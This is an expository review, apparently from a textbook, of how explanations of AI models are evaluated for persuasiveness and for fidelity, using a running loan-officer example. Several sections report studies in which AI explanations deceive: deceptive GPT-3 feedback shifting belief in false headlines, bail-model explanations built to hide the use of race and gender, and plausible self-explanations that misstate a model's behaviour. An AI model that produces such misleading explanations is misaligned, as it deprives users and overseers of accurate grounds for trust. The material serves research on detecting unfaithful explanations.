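Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team had long been to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This is much more ambitious than describing single activations. A complete account has proved difficult, and in December 2026 the team announced that it was focusing on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Translating activations into text is proving easier than giving a complete account. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

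Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes this change as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them.

Some researchers are still hopeful about complete accounts. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable as they are, and that poor tools and design flaws in early networks made them look like jumbles of unrelated concepts. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With the help of newer AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

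Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does, but that a complete picture is hard to guarantee. A neuron that recognizes pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with another neuron. A list of neurons' main meanings could be correct for every neuron on it and still fail the completeness test, because it leaves out what the neurons do in combination.

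## What does it mean for an explanation to persuade?

A complete account of what a language model's neurons do, alone and in combination, would be too much for almost anyone to take in, so an accurate explanation can still fail its audience. Yang and colleagues call success with an audience persuasibility, but researchers who try to measure it have measured four different things:

- *Comprehension* is whether people can work with the explanation. Researchers count how many questions about it people answer correctly, and how long they take.
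- *Plausibility* is whether the explanation looks right to people. The usual measure is its overlap with what human annotators marked as the reason.
- *Reliance* is whether people go along with the model. The measure is the share of its outputs that people accept with the explanation, minus the share they accept without it. Some studies measure a change in belief or confidence instead.
- *Decision benefit* is whether people decide better. The measure is joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that a person using the model gets right, again compared with the share without the explanation.

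In the loan example, the officers' votes (eight of ten for the missed-payment rule, three for the postcode rule) measure plausibility. Comprehension is probably equal for the two rules, since each has a single condition that any officer can apply. The votes don't measure how often the officers would follow the model's decisions, or whether their own decisions would improve. None of these four measures tests whether an explanation is true of the model, which requires a different kind of experiment.

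### Comprehension

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied what makes decision sets hard to use. To keep outside knowledge from helping, they had people recommend meals or medicines to aliens. For each alien, participants saw some observations and a set of rules that a machine-learning system had supposedly learned. (The researchers wrote the rules by hand.) There were three kinds of question:

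- what the system would recommend
- whether a given recommendation fitted the rules
- whether the verdict on a recommendation would change if one observation were different

They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analyzed the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the other criteria. Adding newly defined concepts, such as a name for a combination of symptoms, lengthened response times by around 20 seconds. Making the rules longer added around 10 seconds, and repeating a condition on several lines added a few seconds at most. Surprisingly, people were faster when a combination was spelled out inside each rule than when it had its own name and definition.

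None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the number of correct answers. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing mistakes. A study that counted only correct answers would have missed the differences in speed, and under time pressure the harder rules might well have caused more errors.

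Participants also rated how easy each explanation was to use, and the ratings largely followed response time. But the participants were paid crowd workers, who earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so this result doesn't show that response time is a good measure of satisfaction in general. The ratings also measured ease of use, not belief.

The third kind of question, about a changed observation, produced the most errors. A refused applicant is likely to ask this kind of question to find out whether changing one thing would have changed the decision. But correct answers show only that someone understands the explanation. An officer who perfectly understands the missed-payment rule will still be wrong about what the model does with ten applicants.

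### Plausibility

For pictures, the standard measure of overlap is intersection over union. If *E* is the set of pixels that the explanation highlights and *H* is the set that an annotator marked, then

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|E\cap H|}{|E\cup H|}$$

Suppose an annotator draws a box of 400 pixels around a bird. A heatmap highlights 300 pixels, of which 200 are inside the box. The union has 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 pixels, so the score is 200/500 = 0.4. Another heatmap highlights only the 40 pixels of the beak, all inside the box, and its score is 40/400 = 0.1. If the model recognizes the bird by its beak alone, the second heatmap is the accurate one but gets the lower score.

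Yang and colleagues regard such tests as objective because, in uncontentious tasks like locating an object, different groups of people mark the same thing. They recommend user studies for tasks where annotators would disagree. Agreement about the object's location makes the score repeatable, even though no user has to look at the explanation.

### Explanations fitted to the user

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation has the highest fidelity possible for its form, such as "decision trees less than ten levels deep". A persuasive explanation gives up some of that fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Among rules with one condition, the postcode rule is descriptive because it matches all 100 of the model's decisions, and the missed-payment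 rule is persuasive.

Whether an explanation is descriptive or persuasive depends on how broadly one defines its form. The most faithful ten-level tree is descriptive among ten-level trees, but persuasive compared with a more accurate 40-level tree that nobody can read. Herman counts simplification as a way of persuading, so calling the smaller tree persuasive is not a criticism.

Herman was worried about drift. Researchers test explanation methods on people, publish the methods that do well and copy them. If people prefer explanations that match their expectations, the methods will come to favor those expectations without anyone having chosen this. One remedy is to work in two steps, first building the most faithful explanation and then adapting it, so that researchers can see how much fidelity the second step costs. The other is to state the concession to the user as a formula. With $y_{\text{user}}(x_i)$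 for the output the user expects on input $x_i$, and *g* for the explanation's prediction, the proposed penalty is

$$C_{\text{user}}\sum_i\big(y_{\text{user}}(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2$$

$C_{\text{user}}$ is "user conviction", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the user trusts their own judgment over the explanation. An explanation method would minimize this penalty together with its usual error in matching the model.

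In the loan example, let 1 stand for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and suppose the officers expect the model to refuse everyone with a missed payment. The postcode rule differs from their expectation on ten applicants, so its penalty is $10\,C_{\text{user}}$, and its error in matching the model is 0. The missed-payment rule has no penalty and an error of 10. If the two terms count equally, the postcode rule has the lower total unless conviction is exactly 1, when the rules tie. If the designer doubles the weight of the penalty, the postcode rule's total becomes $20\,C_{\text{user}}$, and the missed-payment rule, though false, has the lower total whenever conviction is above 0.5.

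An explanation that can predict scores between 0 and 1 will instead give a score between the model's decision and the one the officers expect. For an applicant whom the model refuses but the officers would expect it to approve, the total is $(1-g)^2+C_{\text{user}}\,g^2$, where $g$ is the explanation's refusal score and $C_{\text{user}}$ is the officers' conviction. This total is smallest at $g=1/(1+C_{\text{user}})$. With a conviction of 0.25, the explanation gives a refusal score of 0.8 to five people whom the model always refuses.

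The formula makes the concession visible and adjustable, which is better than letting explanations drift unnoticed. But it changes the explanation most for the most confident users, including those who are wrong about the model and most need correcting. Herman did not test the penalty, and acknowledges that finding out what each user expects would take substantial resources.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

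*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. Reliance is easier to observe, but whether an increase in it is good or bad depends on which outputs people accepted.

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice and is right in a share *p* of cases. An explanation raises acceptance by $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ when the advice is right and by $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ when it is wrong. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice means deciding correctly, so

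$$\text{change in joint accuracy}=p\,\Delta_{\text{right}}-(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

The average rise in acceptance has a plus sign in place of the minus. In each row below it is 10 percentage points.

| Model right in | Rise when right | Rise when wrong | Change in correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 20 | 0 | +10 |
| 50% of cases | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% of cases | 0 | 20 | −10 |
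| 75% of cases | 10 | 10 | +5 |
| 25% of cases | 10 | 10 | −5 |

If people become equally more likely to accept right and wrong advice, their decisions improve when the model is usually right and get worse when it is usually wrong. They are no better at telling good advice from bad in either case.

Three recent experiments report both rises. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional language model that was right half the time. The responses included a paragraph of supporting details, links to sources, both, or neither.

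In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high-school graduates judge a model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were right. Each condition had 25 people, who each judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. One group saw only the answer. Other groups also saw the model's reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

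Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. They chose the cars so that the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, as judged by three automotive experts.

| Study | What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | supporting details | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
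| Kim and colleagues | links to sources | 67.2% → 73.4% | 78.2% → 68.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | argument for the answer | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | reasoning text | 60.4% → 75.0% | 54.2% → 54.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | arguments for and against | 60.4% → 67.7% | 54.2% → 46.9% |
| Mishra and colleagues | short explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |

In most of these experiments, the explanation is an argument that the answer is correct and need not describe how the model reached it, as Kim and colleagues state. The results are therefore evidence about persuasion but not about fidelity.

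One-sided explanations (supporting details, an argument for the answer or a short explanation) raised acceptance of right answers by 5 to 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 2 to 5. The larger rise for right answers is weak evidence that these explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong advice. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people already accepted 78% of the wrong answers without an explanation, which left less room for a rise. In the study by Palod and colleagues, each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the 4-point rise for wrong answers could easily be chance.

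Their results also don't fit well with their conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Acceptance of right answers rose by about 15 points, while acceptance of wrong ones stayed the same. Overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with arguments for and against.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the answer was right or how the AI had reached it. Kim and colleagues had participants rate how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with supporting details averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Palod and colleagues asked whether the explanation helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument did best, at 83%, although a different model had written it after the answer was given. The answering model's own reasoning text did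 worst, at 56.5%.

Some additions did make people more suspicious of wrong answers. Links to sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Arguments for and against lowered it by 7. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). For example, one response claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. However, contradictions occurred in the responses to only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed.

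### Confidence and belief

An explanation can change how confident people are in an answer without giving them better grounds for that confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. They used AUC to measure how well the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

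In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, one of the models, the median was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones, and some responses contained only a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements of confidence alone, which the researchers interpreted as evidence of no effect.

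Wording helped more than length. People's estimates became more accurate when explanations began with "I am not sure" or "I am sure" according to the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the trials in which the wording happened to match, rather than testing new participants. Participants' own answers to the questions still did not improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

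*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examines how deliberate deception by an AI system affects people's beliefs. In the study, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after receiving feedback from an AI system. Half the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

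A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so most of the combined effect came from the label. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison was not preregistered, and the difference may arise partly because honest explanations often confirm what readers already think, which leaves less room for their ratings to change.

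The quality of the reasoning affected belief in false headlines, which was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, meaning that its claims would not have settled the matter even if they were true. Invalidity had no significant effect on belief in true headlines. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) is less encouraging about how closely people read. In that study of flawed chains of reasoning, people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's output, and those who agreed and trusted more detected fewer errors.

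### Joint accuracy

By 2020, many studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the model alone did better than people working with it. In one study, people working alone detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the model alone with 87.0%, and the two together with 74.6%. Anything that makes people defer to a model that is more accurate than they are will improve their results, but they would do even better if they let the model decide.

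Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and examples on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. On beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for people alone and 84% for the model. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, higher than either alone. When the display also highlighted the words that most influenced the model, accuracy was 88%, which is not a significant difference. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

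On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and these effects roughly canceled out in the averages. The researchers tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the model was unsure, and they tried explanations written by a person instead of a program, but neither significantly raised joint accuracy. On book reviews, by contrast, explanations helped when the model was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes there were easy for people to spot and participants had learned to rely on it less.

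Mishra and colleagues did find that explanations raised joint accuracy, by about 3 points, which matches the formula (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 3). But their baseline was weaker, since people without explanations did not see the model's confidence either. The gain also came from people deferring more to a model that was usually right. Over the whole experiment, people overruled right advice in 20.8% of cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, and would have reached 75% by always accepting the advice.

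The same experiment also showed some participants separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. These verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. The effect appeared when the two verdicts agreed. Participants treated agreement as a sign that the advice was correct, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was not.

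In the loan example, the officers can make worse decisions when they accept more of the model's decisions. Suppose they know that missed payments predict default. If they believe the model follows the missed-payment rule, they have no reason to check it, so they accept all 100 decisions, of which 90 are right. If they believe it follows the postcode rule, they look up each applicant's payment record. They then accept only 90 of the model's decisions and overrule the other ten, and all 100 final decisions are right.

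### Which users and which task

The experiments show why Yang and colleagues compare persuasibility only for the same users and task. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar each problem was. Among people who thought they might solve it given time, 47.4% of judgments were correct with the answer alone and 64.0% with arguments for and against. Among people who said they knew the answer, the figures were 80.0% and 61.5%. These subgroups are small, so the numbers are rough, but the arguments seem to have helped the first group and possibly distracted the second. A study's overall result would then depend on how many people it recruited from each group.

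Knowledge doesn't always protect people from being misled. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), some participants ignored explanations because they felt confident about the topic. Danry and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. Self-rated knowledge may partly reflect overconfidence.

Persuasiveness scores also depend on the task, as the difference between beer and book reviews shows, and on how often the model is right. Anyone who reports a score should therefore state who the users were, what they had to do, how accurate the model was and what people saw in the comparison condition. Eight out of ten loan officers at the bank accept the missed-payment rule, but the five applicants whom the model refused despite a clean record would reject it because their own files contradict it.

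### The case for persuasiveness

People can't learn from an explanation they don't understand. A 40-level decision tree might reproduce every one of a bank's decisions, but if no one can follow it, no one will learn from it that the bank refuses people because of their postcode. This is a strong reason to want explanations that people understand, but a weaker reason to want ones they find plausible or accept, since people can understand an explanation and be right to reject it.

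Acceptance has some value too, because people often reject good advice. Without explanations or sources, participants in the study by Kim and colleagues rejected a third of the right answers, and 28 wrote that they had gone against answers that lacked an explanation. Persuading people of something true doesn't require tricks. Sources, counterarguments and valid logic all affected what people accepted, although so did mere length.

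A low persuasiveness score is not enough reason to discard an explanation. Yang and colleagues point out that doctors' knowledge is incomplete, especially about new diseases, so an explanation that conflicts with it may be worth investigating.

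## How can fidelity be told apart from agreement with users?

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes the model, whether or not people agree with the explanation. When an explanation conflicts with a doctor's beliefs, the model may have found something new, or the explanation may be wrong about the model. The doctor will be equally surprised in both cases, so a test of fidelity must compare the explanation with what the model does, not with what people expect it to do.

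### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should define and test "faithfulness", how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, separately from "plausibility", how convincing it is to people. Many papers they surveyed confused the two or didn't specify which they were testing. For example, researchers have trained text generators on human-written explanations and used them to explain a model's decisions. The generated explanations tend to sound right, but they may not reflect how the model made those decisions.

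An explanation can be faithful to the model without agreeing with users, or the reverse. To show all four combinations in the loan example, suppose a second model refuses exactly the applicants with a missed payment.

| | Plausible to the loan officers | Implausible to the loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The missed-payment rule, for the second model | The postcode rule, for the bank's model |
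| Unfaithful | The missed-payment rule, for the bank's model | "It refuses people born in March", for the bank's model |

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the plausible explanation given with it for the model's real reasoning. An implausible explanation would have made the judge suspicious.

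They would keep three kinds of evidence out of tests of faithfulness:

- *People's ratings of an explanation's quality.* If people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation.
- *Answer keys written by people.* These record what the model ought to rely on, and an explanation of a wrong prediction should be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one.
- *How well users do at a task with the explanation's help.* An explanation can improve their decisions and still be false.

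They illustrate the last point with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights more, so they make better decisions. But every highlight is false, because the model doesn't rely on any of those words or marks.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they set out without necessarily endorsing them.

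The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a surrogate that predicts differently from the model is unfaithful, and so is any method that gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions. The direct and override programs are a counterexample because they make the same decision about every applicant by different steps. A method that described both correctly would be judged unfaithful.

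The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers who rely on it change an input slightly and mark an explanation method down if the explanation changes but the output doesn't. But suppose a model refuses anyone who earns under $20,000 or owes over $10,000. One applicant earns $19,900 and owes $9,900, and another earns $20,100 and owes $10,100. The applicants are nearly identical, but the model refuses the first because of income and the second because of debt.

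The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Tests that delete the highlighted words rely on this assumption, which doesn't hold in a phrase like "not only good", where the effect of "only" depends on "not".

An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and a critic who looks for such an input can nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to disprove a method's faithfulness with such examples, and would rather know how faithful the method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

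### Changing the model and changing the users

The loan example suggests two tests of whether an explanation method follows the model or its audience.

In a *model swap*, the bank keeps the same loan officers but replaces its model with the one that refuses people for missed payments. A faithful method's explanation must change from the postcode rule to the missed-payment rule. A method that produces whatever the officers expect gives the missed-payment rule for both models.

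In a *user swap*, the bank keeps its model and shows the explanation to different people, such as residents of a flagged area who suspect their postcode counts against them. A faithful method still gives the postcode rule.

| Model uses | Users expect | Faithful method gives | Audience-following method gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Missed payments | Postcode | Missed payments |
| Missed payments | Missed payments | Missed payments | Missed payments |
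| Postcode | Postcode | Postcode | Postcode |

The audience-following method is right in the last two rows only because the users are right. A single test with well-informed users would not reveal that the method follows them.

An explanation's wording and level of detail may differ between audiences, as long as its claim about the model stays the same. Herman's penalty for contradicting users' expectations fails the user swap. When the model refuses an applicant, the penalty lowers the explanation's refusal score if the users would have approved the applicant, but not if they expected the refusal, even though the model is the same in both cases.

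A method can pass both tests without explaining anything about the model. For example, a program could scramble the model's internal numbers and use the result to pick a feature. Its output would usually change when the model changed, and it would never depend on the users.

### Randomizing a network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested image heatmaps with a kind of model swap. They replaced an image classifier's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. At each step they compared the heatmap for a photograph with the original heatmap. A fully randomized network has learned nothing, so if a heatmap reflects what the trained network learned, it should change a great deal. They also shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network until it had memorized over 95% of them,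 and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values during the computation, failed because its heatmaps barely changed when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using any model. Looking at the heatmaps had not exposed the problem because the outline of a bird seems a reasonable explanation for the label "bird".

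With integrated gradients, a method that multiplies accumulated gradients by the input, the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the distinction between evidence for and against the label disappeared almost at once. The correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to zero when signs were counted.

#### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the result depends on the pictures. If a photograph contains a single object in the middle, even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, so similar heatmaps for the trained and untrained networks could both be correct. They built tasks where the correct heatmaps should differ. In one, a network received two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to classify the one that belonged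 to a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed, as plain gradients did. The evidence is mostly example heatmaps, but these are easier to judge than usual because the task determines which part of the image the network has to use.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. One is that a method that outputs random dots gets an excellent score on the test, because a common measure of similarity between heatmaps is provably close to its minimum when the heatmaps are unrelated.

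Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the upper layers cannot use the lake, whatever their weights are, so a faithful heatmap will leave it dark both before and after randomization. In networks where some connections skip layers, randomizing one layer can also leave the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, and a faithful heatmap should then stay similar. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and observed the output, whereas randomization tests ranked plain gradients higher.

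As Yona and Greenfeld say themselves, these objections don't affect the principle that an explanation must depend on the model. The randomization test is harder to interpret than the loan example because nobody knows what a correct heatmap of a random network looks like, whereas the loan example's replacement model follows a known rule. The espresso task is closer to the loan example. If a method fails to distinguish two networks that must look at different things, that is strong evidence against it, but passing a randomization test is only weak evidence in its favor. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heatmaps change a lot after randomization, which shows that its method isn't just detecting edges but doesn't rule out that it is noisy.

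### Explanations built to be trusted

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately constructed explanations to match what their audience wanted. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model for bail decisions should use and which it should leave out. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court, and to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. The model consisted of readable rules, so they could also show it to people directly.

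An algorithm generated three explanations of this model, each a set of rules that imitated the model's decisions. The researchers chose which features each explanation had to include or leave out. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
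|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither pair | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted pair | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per row, the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 70% is large. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. The researchers had told all the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those whose explanation left out race and gender trusted the model anyway.

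The misleading explanations matched the model so well because other features in the data carry much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even when it agrees perfectly with the model. If two features are always equal, a model can use the prohibited one while the explanation uses the permitted one, and the model and explanation will agree on every real case.

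These explanations fail the user swap by design, since different answers from the students would have led to a different explanation of the same model. They could also fail a model swap, because a model that really used jail terms and missed court dates to reach much the same decisions might get the same explanation. A fidelity score computed on ordinary defendants detects neither failure, but changing only a defendant's race and running the model again could detect them.

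Letting users ask questions may also help. In a follow-up, the remaining six students could explore several explanations and ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model.

### Readers as predictors

Simulatability is how well someone who has an explanation can predict what the model will do. Jacovi and Goldberg count it as a test of faithfulness even though it involves people. The model's actual outputs determine whether people's predictions are right. A loan officer who finds the postcode rule absurd can still apply it and predict all 100 decisions correctly.

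Readers can find it too easy to predict the output that an explanation is about, because the explanation may contain the answer. *Counterfactual simulatability* therefore tests whether they can predict the model's outputs on different inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is uncommon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say the same about pork belly, but it said that pork belly would not be hard to find, so the explanation was misleading about the model even though it was sensible.

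In their test, language models write follow-up questions related to an explanation. Readers then work out which answer the explanation implies, or mark the question as undecided. If $C^*$ is the set of questions that are not undecided, $h_e(x')$ is the answer that a reader infers from explanation *e*, and $f(x')$ is the model's answer, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf 1\big[h_e(x')=f(x')\big]$$

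Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84% on yes-or-no questions and 85% to 93% on predicting which of two replies people would prefer, although GPT-4 stood in for the human readers on the second task. As a check, the researchers made the models argue for the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Reasoning the models wrote before answering was no more precise overall than explanations they wrote afterwards.

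People also rated the plausibility of four explanations for each question. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the formula, while the correlation between different people's plausibility ratings was about 0.38. So people agreed to some extent about which explanations were plausible, but plausibility was almost no guide to which ones would help to predict the model. Each explanation had only a few follow-up questions, and all the explanations came from two related models, so a broader comparison might find a stronger link. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that training models to write explanations people like would make the explanations more faithful.

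### How much an explanation adds

Precision can be high because the model is easy to predict without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have readers predict the model's answers twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

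$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If readers correctly predict 80 answers out of 100 without the explanation and 85 with it, the gain is 5/20, or 25%. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanation made the predictions worse.

Loan officers who assume that missed payments decide everything already predict 90 of the bank model's 100 decisions. They prefer the missed-payment rule as an explanation, but it adds nothing to what they already believed. They still predict 90 decisions, so its gain is zero. With the postcode rule they predict all 100, a gain of 100%.

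Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions were about people described in public data sets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign. The two questions in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Five language models, mostly small ones, acted as the readers, some of which were also among the 18 tested.

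Explanations improved the readers' predictions for all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

Across the ten models whose results the paper lists, the share of cases in which all five readers were wrong after reading the explanation ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

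#### Another model's explanation

A gain could also come from useful background information unrelated to the particular model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in every family, most for GPT-5 (from 35.9% to 31.7%) and least for Gemma 3 (from 35.0% to 33.2%). They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks.

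But about nine tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation. Models that give the same answer may often have similar reasons, so the borrowed explanations could be largely true. Or the explanations may mainly teach the reader what raises the risk of diabetes. We can't tell from the results which of these happened, so the size of the gain doesn't directly measure fidelity to one model. The difference between a model's own explanation and a borrowed one is more specific to that model, and it was at most 4.3 points.

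These readers were language models, so the study doesn't show how much people would gain. Hong and Roth (2026) made a similar comparison with both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

### Other reasons for good and bad predictions

If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader will expect it to answer that pigs can too. A model that wrongly believes pigs aren't omnivores will answer no, and its explanation will look unfaithful even though the model followed it. Chen and colleagues have readers supply such missing facts from ordinary human knowledge, because finding out what the model believes about each case would take too long. Mayne and colleagues reduce the problem by testing each explanation on a question similar to the one it was given for.

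An explanation often repeats the model's answer, and a reader can guess that the model will answer a similar question the same way. Mayne and colleagues show readers the original answer in both rounds, so repeating it can't account for the gain in how well readers predict the model.

The result depends on which counterfactual inputs the researchers choose. If a reader believes the missed-payment rule, they will correctly predict 90% of decisions in the bank's first city but only 50% in the second. If the researchers always changed missed payments and postcode together, the reader would predict every decision correctly. Chen and colleagues let language models write the follow-up questions, which can produce unrealistic cases. Mayne and colleagues avoid this by using real cases, but these preserve the correlations that made the misleading bail explanations so accurate. Allowing only one or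 two features to differ helps, because some pairs will then separate correlated features. The best check would include pairs chosen to separate them.

If a model answers the same question differently on different runs, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and estimated that the highest possible gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for one of the Gemma models. The actual gains were about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

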